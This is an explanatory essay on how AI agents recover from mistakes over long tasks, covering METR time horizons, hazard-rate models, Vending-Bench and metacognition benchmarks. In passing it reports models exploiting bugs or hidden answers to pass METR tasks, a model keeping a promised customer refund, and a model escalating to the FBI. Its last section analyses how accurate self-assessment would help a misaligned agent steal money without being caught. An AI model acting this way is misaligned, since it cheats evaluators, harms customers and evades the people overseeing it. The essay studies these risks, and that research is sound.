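Most agent software does not supply this kind of regulation for a whole task. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) argues that this requires a separate layer that monitors the entire run and intervenes when something goes wrong. Existing retry loops usually revise one answer at a time. Such a loop could make the coding agent redo a failed edit, but would not detect that the agent had spent the whole afternoon making successful edits to the wrong part of the shop.

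## Recovering from errors over long tasks

The longer an agent works, the more mistakes it is likely to make, and the more its success depends on correcting them. Suppose fixing the payment bug takes the coding agent 100 steps, such as opening a file or changing a line, and it has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each step. It will make two mistakes on average and has a 13% chance of making none. If one uncorrected mistake ruins the fix, an agent that never corrects itself will fail about 87% of the time.

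Let e be the chance of a mistake on each step, r the share of mistakes that the agent repairs, and n the number of steps. A step does lasting damage only if the agent makes a mistake and then fails to repair it, which has a probability of e(1 − r). The chance of getting through all n steps is therefore (1 − e(1 − r))^n. With a 2% chance of a mistake on each step, this gives:

| Share of mistakes repaired | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length at which success is 50% |
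|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 13% | almost 0% | 34 steps |
| 80% | 96% | 67% | 2% | 173 steps |
| 95% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

Repairing 80% of mistakes makes little difference on a ten-step task but makes success five times as likely on a 100-step one. The task length at which an agent succeeds half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by the chance of an unrepaired mistake at each step, so it doubles whenever the share of mistakes left unrepaired halves. Raising the repair rate from 0% to 50% doubles that length, and so does raising it from 90% to 95%. An agent that already recovers well can therefore gain a lot from a small further improvement.

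The formula also shows why recovery is hard to measure from results alone. An agent that makes mistakes on 2% of steps and repairs 80% of those mistakes has the same success rate as one that makes mistakes on 0.4% of steps and repairs none.

The formula's assumptions don't hold in real tasks. It counts every unrepaired mistake as fatal, but a coding agent that opens the wrong file usually loses only a few seconds. It ignores the time repairs take and the new mistakes they can introduce. It also assumes that steps are independent, but one false belief (for example, that the shop never resends a payment request) can cause mistakes at many steps.

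An agent can finish many more long tasks if its mistakes cluster in a few of them. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of making a mistake at every step and never repairs one. It would finish about 13% of its 100-step tasks. If it instead made no mistakes on 80% of tasks and erred on 10% of steps in the rest, its average would still be 2% per step, but it would finish about 80% of them.

### METR's time horizons

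Researchers can rarely count every mistake an agent makes, so they more often measure how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR runs an agent several times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to its success rates. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. This horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent can work, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

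The horizon has grown very quickly. At the start of 2026, the longest that METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

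Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They attributed its growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. As part of their evidence, they sorted failed runs by cause. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1, from 2024. Failures from giving up too early rose from 8 to 16. These samples are small, and o1's failures probably came from harder tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But the fall in repeated actions fits the card-sorting results, in which the best newer models almost never returned to a rule that had already failed.

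The horizon's exact value is much less certain than its growth. Very long tasks are scarce, and paying experts to complete them is expensive. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the set included 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Cotra, who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The November update added longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of their human times are also estimates.

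Cheating makes the measurement even harder. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to exploit bugs or use forbidden shortcuts. If an agent succeeds by finding the hidden answer, its success is not evidence that it can recover from a mistake.

Horizons on ordinary work may also be far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the two companies' figures at about 16 and nine minutes. These ratios compare different kinds of task, and the longer horizons are extrapolated, so they do not show that METR measured its tasks wrongly. But METR's tasks are self-contained and have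 clear criteria for success, whereas a colleague's request is often neither self-contained nor clear about what counts as success. An agent that cannot tell what counts as success will have more trouble noticing its mistakes, and therefore repairing them.

### Whether failure becomes more likely as a task goes on

The recovery formula gives every step the same chance of ruining the task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes the same idea for METR's data, but replaces steps with the minutes a human would need for the task. If an agent has the same risk of failing in each of those minutes, its chance of success halves every time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. That amount is the agent's half-life, and it equals the agent's 50% time horizon.

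Under this simple model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one sixty-ninth. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person an hour would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than a minute.

Ord had changed his mind by February 2026. Another researcher had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to the same kind of data. It has an extra number, k, which is 1 if the risk of failure per minute (the "hazard") is constant, below 1 if the risk falls as the task goes on, and above 1 if it rises. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports, k was significantly below 1 for every model. It was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent or person with the same 50% horizon, these values give the following chances of success:

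| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | k = 1 (constant risk) | k = 0.6 (AI agents) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as long | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The same | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times as long | 6% | 20% | 31% |

The last row is consistent with people being better than AI agents at recovering from errors and keeping a long job on track, but it doesn't establish this. Newer models did not have clearly lower values of k, and most of their improvement came from a lower risk at every length. Ord also warns that the data don't settle which curve to use. METR's usual curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and predicts a 99% horizon 20 times as long, so it is unclear how short a task has to be for these agents to complete it 99% of the time.

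A deeper problem with reading k this way is that a horizon curve combines tasks of different difficulty. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve therefore cannot reveal whether the risk of failure falls during a task. For example, the agent that never makes a mistake on 80% of tasks and makes one on 10% of steps in the rest has a constant risk within every task. But after 50 steps it has already failed at nearly all the tasks where it makes mistakes, so the average risk among the remaining tasks has fallen from 2% per step to almost nothing. The average alone would wrongly suggest that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

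METR's own data contain this kind of variation. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao's solution is to use repeated runs of the same task. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a two-hour task with the same level of risk, because both require two hours without failure. If the risk rises during a task, the two short runs are more likely to succeed because they avoid the riskier second hour. If the risk falls, the single long run is more likely to succeed. This comparison works even when tasks differ in difficulty, provided the mix of difficulty is the same at every length and one run's result does not affect another's.

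In METR's public data, Zhao found no model whose risk clearly fell during a task. For the five strongest models in METR's older data set, which include o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the risk appeared to rise. The newer data set gave a weaker result. The risk appeared to rise for three of the five strong models that Zhao could test the same way, using runs launched at different times. In a separate analysis using all pairs of runs but only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten strong models showed a clear rise.

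A real rise could mean that mistakes accumulate and make later steps harder. It could also mean that difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than the time a person needs, in which case the rise would have nothing to do with recovery. Zhao argues that researchers would have to observe the same task at several lengths to find out which explanation is right.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also concludes that the failure rate accelerates, and reports that agents' success can collapse within as few as 16 steps when they direct their own work. Its projections are harder to interpret, because it starts from an average reliability of 61% per step but projects success rates of 42% on eight-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks. A constant 61% chance of success at each step would give only 2% after eight steps, so the projections presumably average over agents or tasks with very different reliability.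 If so, an average error rate is a poor guide to how a particular agent will do on a long task.

### Experiments on recovery itself

Researchers can test how well a model recovers from mistakes, separately from how well it avoids them, by inserting the mistakes themselves. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Akshit Sinha and colleagues, did this with a simple task that required no special knowledge or planning. Each model received a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, the researchers named some of the words and asked the model to keep a running total of their numbers. Many models that were nearly perfect on a single turn lost track of the total over many turns.

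The researchers then rewrote the record of the model's earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the more likely the model was to make another, an effect they called "self-conditioning". This may happen because language models learn to continue the patterns in a text, including a pattern of errors. Larger models without reasoning still had the problem, but models that reasoned before each answer largely did not.

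Self-conditioning violates the formula's assumption that steps are independent, because an unrepaired mistake makes the next one more likely. This suggests that an agent may do better by starting again with a clean record than by continuing. Cao and colleagues took a similar precaution by designing their scaffold to withhold the model's full earlier reasoning from each new attempt.

However, the experiment measures only part of recovery. It tests whether a model adds the right numbers on the turn after a wrong total, not whether it can find a mistake in a program and undo its effects. The finding about reasoning models is more relevant to current systems than the one about models without reasoning, because most coding agents now use reasoning models.

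Recovery-Bench, which the agent company Letta released in August 2025, is closer to ordinary work. Letta took failed attempts at command-line tasks and had another agent take over from the point of failure. That agent might find altered files, half-installed software and a record of the first agent's wrong ideas. Models ranked differently in this test than when they started the original tasks from scratch, so recovery seems to require something that a fresh start does not test.

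A low score on such a benchmark does not by itself show poor recovery, because tasks that one agent has already failed are likely to be harder than average. Measuring recovery requires comparing the same model's results on the same tasks when it starts clean and when it starts from another agent's failed attempt. Inheriting a failure may also be easier in one way than recovering from its own, since the new agent knows that something has gone wrong. In the payment example, the agent would receive a colleague's three failed edits and be told that none of them worked.

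In *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* (2025), Kunlun Zhu and colleagues presented AgentErrorBench, a collection of failed runs from simulated household tasks, online shopping and questions that require research. They labelled each mistake by whether it came from memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system. They found that a single early mistake often caused a chain of later ones. Their debugging method looks for the mistake that started the chain and has the agent try again from there with feedback about what went wrong. It raised task success by up to 26% in relative terms, which would turn a 50% success rate into 63%.

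This is encouraging evidence that some failed runs were close to succeeding. But a collection of failures can't show how often agents recover, because it leaves out the runs in which an agent made the same early mistake, repaired it and succeeded. Even if agents repaired 95% of their planning mistakes and only 20% of their memory mistakes, planning mistakes could still account for most of the collected failures because they were much more common.

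Zhao proposes running nested versions of the same task repeatedly and inserting errors into them, which would help fill this gap. Researchers could insert the same wrong edit after ten steps of the payment job and after 80, then count how often the agent repaired it in each case. They could also run the job without the edit to check how often the agent would have failed anyway.

### Running a vending machine

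Some failures develop over hundreds of steps and would be hard to produce by inserting a single error. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the company Andon Labs studied such failures in *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. The model orders stock, sets prices, refills the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Each of these tasks is easy, but a run can use more than 20 million tokens.

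Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on average, turning $500 into a net worth of about $2,200, while the one human player reached $844. Yet every model had some runs that went badly wrong, usually after it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck on something irrelevant, and the models rarely recovered.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly assumed that its stock had already arrived, so its attempt to refill the machine failed. The model eventually decided that the business had failed and declared it closed, although the simulation had no way to close it. When the daily fee continued, the model treated the charge as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. Checking the stock again after the delivery date would have fixed the original mistake.

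The model noticed that something was wrong but misidentified the cause, and each new explanation built on the last. It took the failed refill as evidence that the business was collapsing, and then took the fee as evidence of theft. A rule to try something else after a failure would not have helped much, because the model was already trying new things. It needed to go back and check the belief that had led to the later errors.

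The researchers found no clear link between when these breakdowns happened and when the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, filled up. Running out of memory is therefore not enough to explain the breakdowns, and a larger context window might not have prevented them.

Newer models have done much better at this kind of work. Andon Labs released a second version of the test in November 2025. A model again starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was finishing with about $8,000 on average. The two versions have different rules, so their balances aren't comparable, but a model could hardly earn that much if it regularly abandoned the business after a late delivery. Better recovery was only one reason for the profits, since Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.6 had promised a customer a refund and then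 kept the money.

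## Whether it is separate from general capability

Newer models recover from mistakes better than older ones, but they are also better at mathematics, programming and almost everything else that researchers test. The improvement in recovery may therefore just reflect greater general capability. If self-monitoring and strategy selection are a separate ability, two coding agents could fix the same share of bugs even though one stops after three failed edits and the other continues all night.

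### What would count as evidence

Psychologists who propose a new human ability usually look for three things, which also make sense for models:

- Different tests of the ability agree with one another, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others.
- The results differ from those of general capability tests.
- The tests predict something that general scores do not, such as which of two equally skilled agents will waste more time on a failing method.

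None of these is enough alone. A score may be unrelated to general capability only because it is random and measures nothing. Two tests of self-monitoring may agree only because strong models do well on both.

### A single factor behind most benchmarks

The best evidence for one general ability comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. Haznitrama and colleagues applied it to the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, so it explained at least 58% of the variation in each benchmark's scores.

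A model's score on one of these benchmarks is therefore a good guide to its scores on the others. But the analysis can't show whether self-monitoring belongs to the same factor, because factor analysis can only group the tests it includes. If none of the ten benchmarks measures how well a model judges its own work, no metacognition factor can appear, even if the ability is distinct. Researchers would need to add several such benchmarks, since an odd result on only one could reflect a quirk of that test.

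The wide range of models probably also makes the general factor look stronger. The 156 models presumably run from small, old ones to large, new ones, and scores on nearly any two benchmarks will rise together across that range. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary rise together among children aged four to fourteen, but the link almost disappears among ten-year-olds. Two leading models released in the same month could still differ a lot in self-monitoring.

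Haznitrama and colleagues' tests give mixed evidence. Across ten models, the average score on their three tests, which include card sorting, correlated at 0.86 with the average score on 11 standard benchmarks. One part of the tests, picture puzzles in which a model completes a pattern of shapes, behaved more like a separate ability. Scores on these puzzles had almost no correlation with the general average (0.09) but correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract puzzles, although the second figure is based on only six models.

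Card sorting, the part closest to strategy selection, did not show this pattern. Its hardest text version had a correlation of only 0.24 with a different task-switching test, a result chance could easily produce with only ten models. The two tests may not measure the same thing, because the other test requires only one switch per question, while card sorting requires a model to keep working out new rules.

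### A ranking that did not survive correction

The most striking claim that self-monitoring is separate from general capability came from Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on 8,000 factual questions at seven randomness settings, which gave 224,000 answers. It measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to the words of its own answer. According to a survey by Liu and colleagues, ranking the models by AUROC gave exactly the opposite order from ranking them by meta-d′/d′, a ratio that corrects for skill at the task. An earlier version of Cacioli's paper also reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was.

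Cacioli has since withdrawn both results. The ratio requires two kinds of item, which open-ended questions don't have. Cacioli had used right and wrong answers instead, so both halves of the ratio came from the same data and it stayed close to 1 by construction. The automatic marking also often rejected right answers that appeared inside longer sentences, and it missed 53% of one model's right answers but 26% of another's.

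Even on suitable tasks, the ratio may not fully remove the effect of skill. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends using the ratio whenever possible, but notes that researchers have recently challenged the view that it is independent of task ability.

The July 2026 version of Cacioli's paper replaces the ratio with the share of uncertainty about an answer's correctness that the model's confidence removes. In the earlier ten-task example, this would be 0% for Model A, which gave every task the same forecast, and 100% for Model B, whose forecasts separated every success from every failure. These are the corrected results:

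| Model | Accuracy, trivia | AUROC, trivia | Uncertainty removed, trivia | Uncertainty removed, second question set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 47.8% | 0.85 | 30.0% | 14.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.0% | 0.79 | 20.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 58.4% | 0.83 | 26.3% | 15.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7% | 0.76 | 15.1% | 10.8% |

AUROC and the new measure now rank the models in the same order on trivia. The most accurate model still has the least informative confidence, and the rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness is −0.80. But with only four models, a correlation at least that negative would occur by chance one time in six, and on the second set of questions the correlation was zero.

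One comparison in the table is still good evidence of a difference that accuracy doesn't explain. Mistral and the instruction-tuned Llama were almost equally accurate on trivia, but Llama's confidence removed more of the uncertainty on both sets of questions. Its advantage on trivia was too large to be sampling error, but uneven marking could explain part of it. Cacioli warns that some uneven marking remains, and Mistral's results changed the most when the marking improved.

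Cacioli also found that more random answers were less accurate, but confidence stayed about as informative in three of the four models. This apparent separation between skill and self-monitoring may come from how confidence was measured. When an answer goes wrong because the model picked an unlikely word, the answer automatically has a low probability, so it would count as low-confidence without any judgement by the model.

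The paper's evidence on prediction has a similar weakness. Ranking the models by how informative their confidence was gave the same order as ranking them by how much accuracy they gained when allowed to skip their least confident answers. Accuracy did not predict this gain. However, both rankings come from the same answers and confidence values, so they would be expected to agree. A stronger test would use confidence on trivia to predict which models stop when they should on another task.

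### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) is a larger comparison of newer models. It tested 20, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 524 questions in six areas. In five areas, the model answered each question and then chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer. The main score is the percentage of wrong answers withdrawn minus the percentage of right answers withdrawn. A model that keeps every answer or withdraws every answer scores zero.

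Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest withdrawal score, 39 points, but ranked ninth in accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked second on withdrawal and thirteenth in accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and withdrawal score was 0.16, which is close to no relationship. The paper's abstract describes the two rankings as "largely inverted", but inverted rankings would give a strongly negative correlation. With so few models, the true correlation could be between about −0.3 and 0.56.

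If the true figure is near zero, the battery measures something other than accuracy, though not necessarily self-monitoring, because a model's willingness to withdraw answers also affects the score. The paper's argument that the results reflect more than response style relies partly on the inverted ranking in the trivia research, which Cacioli has now withdrawn. Cacioli also later found a scoring error in an analysis of the battery, so its figures are best treated as provisional.

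### Whether it rises with capability

Liu and colleagues' survey describes exceptions to the general link between model size and metacognition. Sha and colleagues found that in some families of reasoning models, the smallest model was best at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, although the study only tested manipulating digits. Barkan and colleagues found that metacognition improved with capability only among Claude models.

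*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) is the widest comparison so far. In March and April 2026, 33 models each answered up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, ranged from 0.50 (chance) for the tiny Gemma 3 1B to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemma was also the least accurate model, and Opus 4.6 tied for the most accurate.

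Between these extremes, capability predicted a model's score much less well. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of 0.65, while the company's two open-weight GPT-oss models scored about 0.80. All eight Anthropic models scored 0.71 or higher, including the small Haiku 4.5. How a developer trains its models may therefore matter as much as their capability, although the atlas can't separate the effect of training from other differences between companies.

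AUROC can also rise without any improvement in self-monitoring. If a model learns the answers to questions that it used to get confidently wrong, its most misleading forecasts disappear, even if it judges its remaining mistakes no better. To separate this from better judgement, Cacioli took the questions that an older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence and checked how a newer model did on them:

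| Older and newer model | AUROC | Confident errors by the older model | Share the newer model got right | Change in confidence where still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 to 0.77 | 321 | 83% | −2.7 points |
| Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 | 0.71 to 0.80 | 80 | 35% | −7.9 points |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 0.80 to 0.79 | 66 | 38% | +0.2 points |

Gemma's large gain came mostly from greater knowledge. It was still very confident in its wrong answers, averaging 91% confidence on questions that only the newer version missed. Opus 4.5, in contrast, became less confident in its remaining errors, which Cacioli interprets as better monitoring.

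That interpretation is plausible, but Opus 4.5 also lowered its confidence by about eight points on the questions that it now got right. On this set of difficult questions, it had become more cautious in general without getting better at telling which ones it would miss. Its AUROC over the whole test could still rise if it had recognised that these questions were harder than the rest.

The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 is better evidence that self-monitoring can be separate from general capability, because accuracy kept improving while AUROC stayed flat. The battery's calibration task also showed no single trend with model size, as the withdrawal score rose among GPT-5.4 models, fell among Qwen models and stayed level among Gemma models. The fall among Qwen models is doubtful, though, because the largest was a specialised coding model, and it had the highest average score over five tasks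 of the three that Cacioli compared.

### One ability or several

If self-monitoring is one ability, models should rank in roughly the same order on the atlas and the battery. Across the 20 models in both, the rank correlation was 0.00.

Noise in the tests can't easily explain the low correlation. Random halves of the atlas correlated at 0.87, and two halves of the battery at 0.51. Adjusted for the full length of each test, the reliabilities are about 0.93 and 0.68. If both tests measured the same ability, their expected correlation would be around √(0.93 × 0.68), or 0.8. With a sample of 20 models, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.44, so the tests might overlap somewhat, but they are clearly not interchangeable.

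Some of the disagreement probably arises because a model can have a useful confidence signal without acting on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.77 in the atlas, but the model kept 96% of its wrong answers in the battery. Its confidence may have been lower for wrong answers, but rarely low enough for it to withdraw them. Most models in MetaLoop likewise had usable confidence signals but bet badly. Gemma 3 27B showed the reverse pattern. It withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones in the battery, but its stated confidence in the atlas was little better than chance. A gap between monitoring and action can't explain that case. Stating confidence as a number may be a separate skill, or the model may have been better at judging its answers to the battery's questions.

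The battery's sixth task tests how a model regulates its effort before answering. The model can answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for quarter credit. The rate of direct answers correlated only 0.17 with the withdrawal score. Cacioli concludes that judging an answer afterwards and regulating effort beforehand appear to be separate. The main example is Sonnet 4.6, which had the best withdrawal score but answered 98.6% of these questions directly.

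The reward scheme makes this weak evidence. Since a hint halves the credit, answering directly is the best choice whenever a model has more than a 50% chance of being right. Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit, so answering almost everything directly was close to the best policy. A test of regulation would need more questions that the model should not answer directly.

Self-monitoring also varies by subject, but the evidence is stronger for models as a group than for any single model. In the atlas, average AUROC was highest for applied and professional subjects (0.75) and lowest for natural science and formal reasoning (both 0.66). Applied subjects ranked first in all 500 random resamples of the questions. In the trivia research, the four small models' confidence was also least informative in science and technology.

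This doesn't necessarily mean that models have a separate self-monitoring ability for each subject, because mistakes may be easier for anyone to spot in some subjects' questions than in others. The atlas asked for an answer and a confidence rating but not for any working, and a skipped step in a calculation may be harder for a model to notice than a gap in medical knowledge. Subjects in the same group were also no more alike in AUROC than subjects in different groups, so the groups were not natural units.

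For individual models, a subject-by-subject profile is mostly noise. When Cacioli split each model's questions in half at random, the two profiles had a median correlation of 0.16. Strong models make so few mistakes in each subject that one or two can change the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro is probably an exception. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.89 on applied subjects, but did no better than chance (0.49) on natural science. A user who saw only its overall score of 0.71 would not know about this difference.

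### Where strategy selection belongs

Most of this evidence concerns confidence in quiz answers, which is fairly different from changing course during a long task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader taxonomy from Google DeepMind that divides general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition.

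The taxonomy splits strategy selection among several of its faculties. Metacognition covers estimating the chance of success, noticing errors, changing strategy to correct them and choosing how to learn. Executive functions cover planning, suppressing a habitual response and switching between ways of thinking. Problem solving, which combines other faculties, draws on knowledge of which strategies tend to work.

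In the payment example, detecting that the third edit has failed would be metacognition. Dropping the idea that the payment function is at fault could be metacognitive error correction or executive flexibility. Working out what to read next would be planning. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and note that some researchers consider metacognitive control an executive function. They also list a system's typical problem-solving strategies among its propensities, which the taxonomy doesn't cover. An agent's ability to switch strategies would therefore need a different test from its tendency to do so.

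Burnell and colleagues drew their taxonomy from research on people and call it a starting point, so it is not evidence that these faculties are separate in models. They propose testing models on private tasks for each faculty and comparing the results with those of a representative sample of adults. The resulting profile would list ten scores even if all ten rose and fell together. But the same models would take a set of different metacognition tests, which the factor analysis of standard benchmarks lacked. Burnell and colleagues list metacognition among the areas where benchmark coverage currently has large gaps.

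### The dispute over introspection

The case for treating self-monitoring as separate from general capability would be stronger if models could inspect their own internal states, because no amount of skill at understanding a task would give them that information. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports some evidence that they can. The researchers added patterns representing particular concepts to the internal activity of Claude models and tested whether the models could detect the change. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models tested, did best but still usually failed.

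Singh and colleagues argue that such results don't establish introspection in a strong sense, which they say requires two things. The model's report must depend on something inside the model that can't be inferred from the input alone. The report must also come from a representation of the model's own state, rather than being triggered directly by that state. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an internal number passed some threshold could be very accurate without representing its own state.

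Singh and colleagues found that one well-known kind of test fails the first condition. In research by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, models predicted how strongly they would hold to a fact they knew, such as the capital of France, when a text contradicted it. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the two names involved, such as "France" and "Rome". It sorted the cases into three levels of strength with 50% accuracy, compared with 46% for Llama-3-70B's predictions about itself. For Gemma-3-27B, the classifier's accuracy was 57% and the model's was 48%. Some facts are evidently easier to dislodge than others, and the names alone help predict which.

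Singh and colleagues then added a condition to the test of whether models detect inserted concepts. They left the model's internal activity alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported this as an inserted thought. Even when "prompt manipulation" was offered as a possible answer, the models couldn't reliably tell it apart from an inserted thought. They may have been detecting only that something was unusual. The researchers could not run the test on the original Claude models, which might have done better.

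Their paper also describes a more successful experiment, in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices, for example between apartments, according to randomly chosen weights for features such as size. The training never stated the weights. When the models later described their weights, the descriptions correlated at about 0.5 with the weights that drove their choices. Untrained models could not guess the weights, so the trained models did not infer them from the question alone. The trained models may still have been recalling a stored fact about themselves without observing their own decisions.

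Most of this criticism doesn't apply to a purely behavioural definition of self-monitoring. Singh and colleagues direct it at the claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect themselves, and they accept that the researchers they criticise define introspection by what it does. If the coding agent reads three identical error messages, concludes that its method isn't working and switches to another, it has monitored and regulated its work, whether or not it inspected its internal states.

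But the objection does weaken the case that self-monitoring is separate from general capability. If the agent judges its prospects only by reading the task and the error messages, any equally capable model could make the same judgement from the same text. This fits the shared sense of difficulty reported in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* and the mostly identical predictions of Kaddour and colleagues' three coding models. However, Singh and colleagues cite research by Binder and colleagues in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models with the same information.

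Researchers could test this directly by asking two equally capable agents to forecast their own and each other's success. If neither agent were better at forecasting its own success, the forecasts would contain no special self-knowledge. That still wouldn't settle whether strategy selection is separate from general capability, because two programmers who both see that a fix is failing can differ in how soon they abandon it. To measure that difference, researchers would have to match agents on ordinary coding skill, give them the same misleading bugs, and count how many edits each makes before trying a different approach. The comparisons of many models described here did not do this, nor did they include GPT-6 or Claude Fable models.

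## How better self-assessment could raise or lower the danger

An agent that can tell in advance which attempts will fail can avoid making them. In the payment example, the coding agent turns down a fix it would have got wrong, and the shop avoids a new bug. But suppose the agent were trying to move some of the shop's money into another account. A failed transfer could alert the programmer, so better self-assessment would make the agent harder to catch by letting it attempt only the transfers that would work.

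### Knowing which jobs to take

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, turned the argument for greater danger into a simple model of how an AI agent might acquire resources. Someone offers the agent a series of contracts, and it accepts or declines each one. A success earns a reward r, and a failure costs c. The agent is capable of doing a share f of the tasks. TPR is the share of those doable tasks that it accepts, and FPR is the share of undoable tasks that it accepts. (They are the true and false positive rates, the two quantities behind AUROC.) The agent's expected profit per contract offered is:

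r × f × TPR − c × (1 − f) × FPR

Suppose a success earns $1, a failure costs $1, and the agent can complete half the contracts it is offered. An agent with perfect self-knowledge accepts exactly the ones it can complete and earns an average of $0.50 per contract offered. An agent that accepts every contract, or accepts them at random, earns nothing on average because its gains and losses cancel out.

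To see where real models fall between these extremes, Barkan and colleagues used models' forecasts on BigCodeBench, weighting the tasks so that each model could do half of them. They first took the forecasts at face value, accepting any contract with a stated chance of success above 50%. GPT-4.1 was so overconfident that this rule accepted every contract, and it earned nothing. The researchers then corrected for its overconfidence by using its actual results to find the most profitable threshold, which was 97%. At that threshold, GPT-4.1 earned about $0.10 per contract, a fifth of the maximum. To earn that much, an agent has to accept doable tasks 20 percentage points more often than undoable ones, for example by accepting 60% of the doable tasks and 40% of the others.

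More capable models did not earn more in any of the three families once the weighting removed their advantage in coding skill. The least capable model, Llama 3 70B, appears to have earned the most because it was less overconfident than the rest.

Such weak discrimination is useful only when the tasks are neither too easy nor too hard. If the agent in the 60% and 40% example could do 70% of the tasks, it would earn $0.30 per contract, but it would earn $0.40 by accepting everything. If it could do only 30%, it would lose $0.10 per contract and would do better to decline everything. Its choices beat both accepting everything and declining everything only when it can do between 40% and 60% of the tasks. The real models could adjust their thresholds to the difficulty of the tasks, but they too did significantly better than chance only in a fairly narrow middle range.

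Barkan and colleagues also modelled other threats in which accurate self-knowledge would help a model with bad aims.

### When failures are expensive

The value of self-knowledge also depends on what a failure costs. This table gives the expected profit per contract when a success earns $1 and the agent can do half the tasks:

| Cost of a failure | Best result without self-knowledge | Accepts 60% of doable and 40% of undoable tasks | Perfect self-knowledge |
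|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.45 (accept everything) | $0.28 | $0.50 |
| $1 | $0 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| $10 | $0 (decline everything) | −$1.70 | $0.50 |

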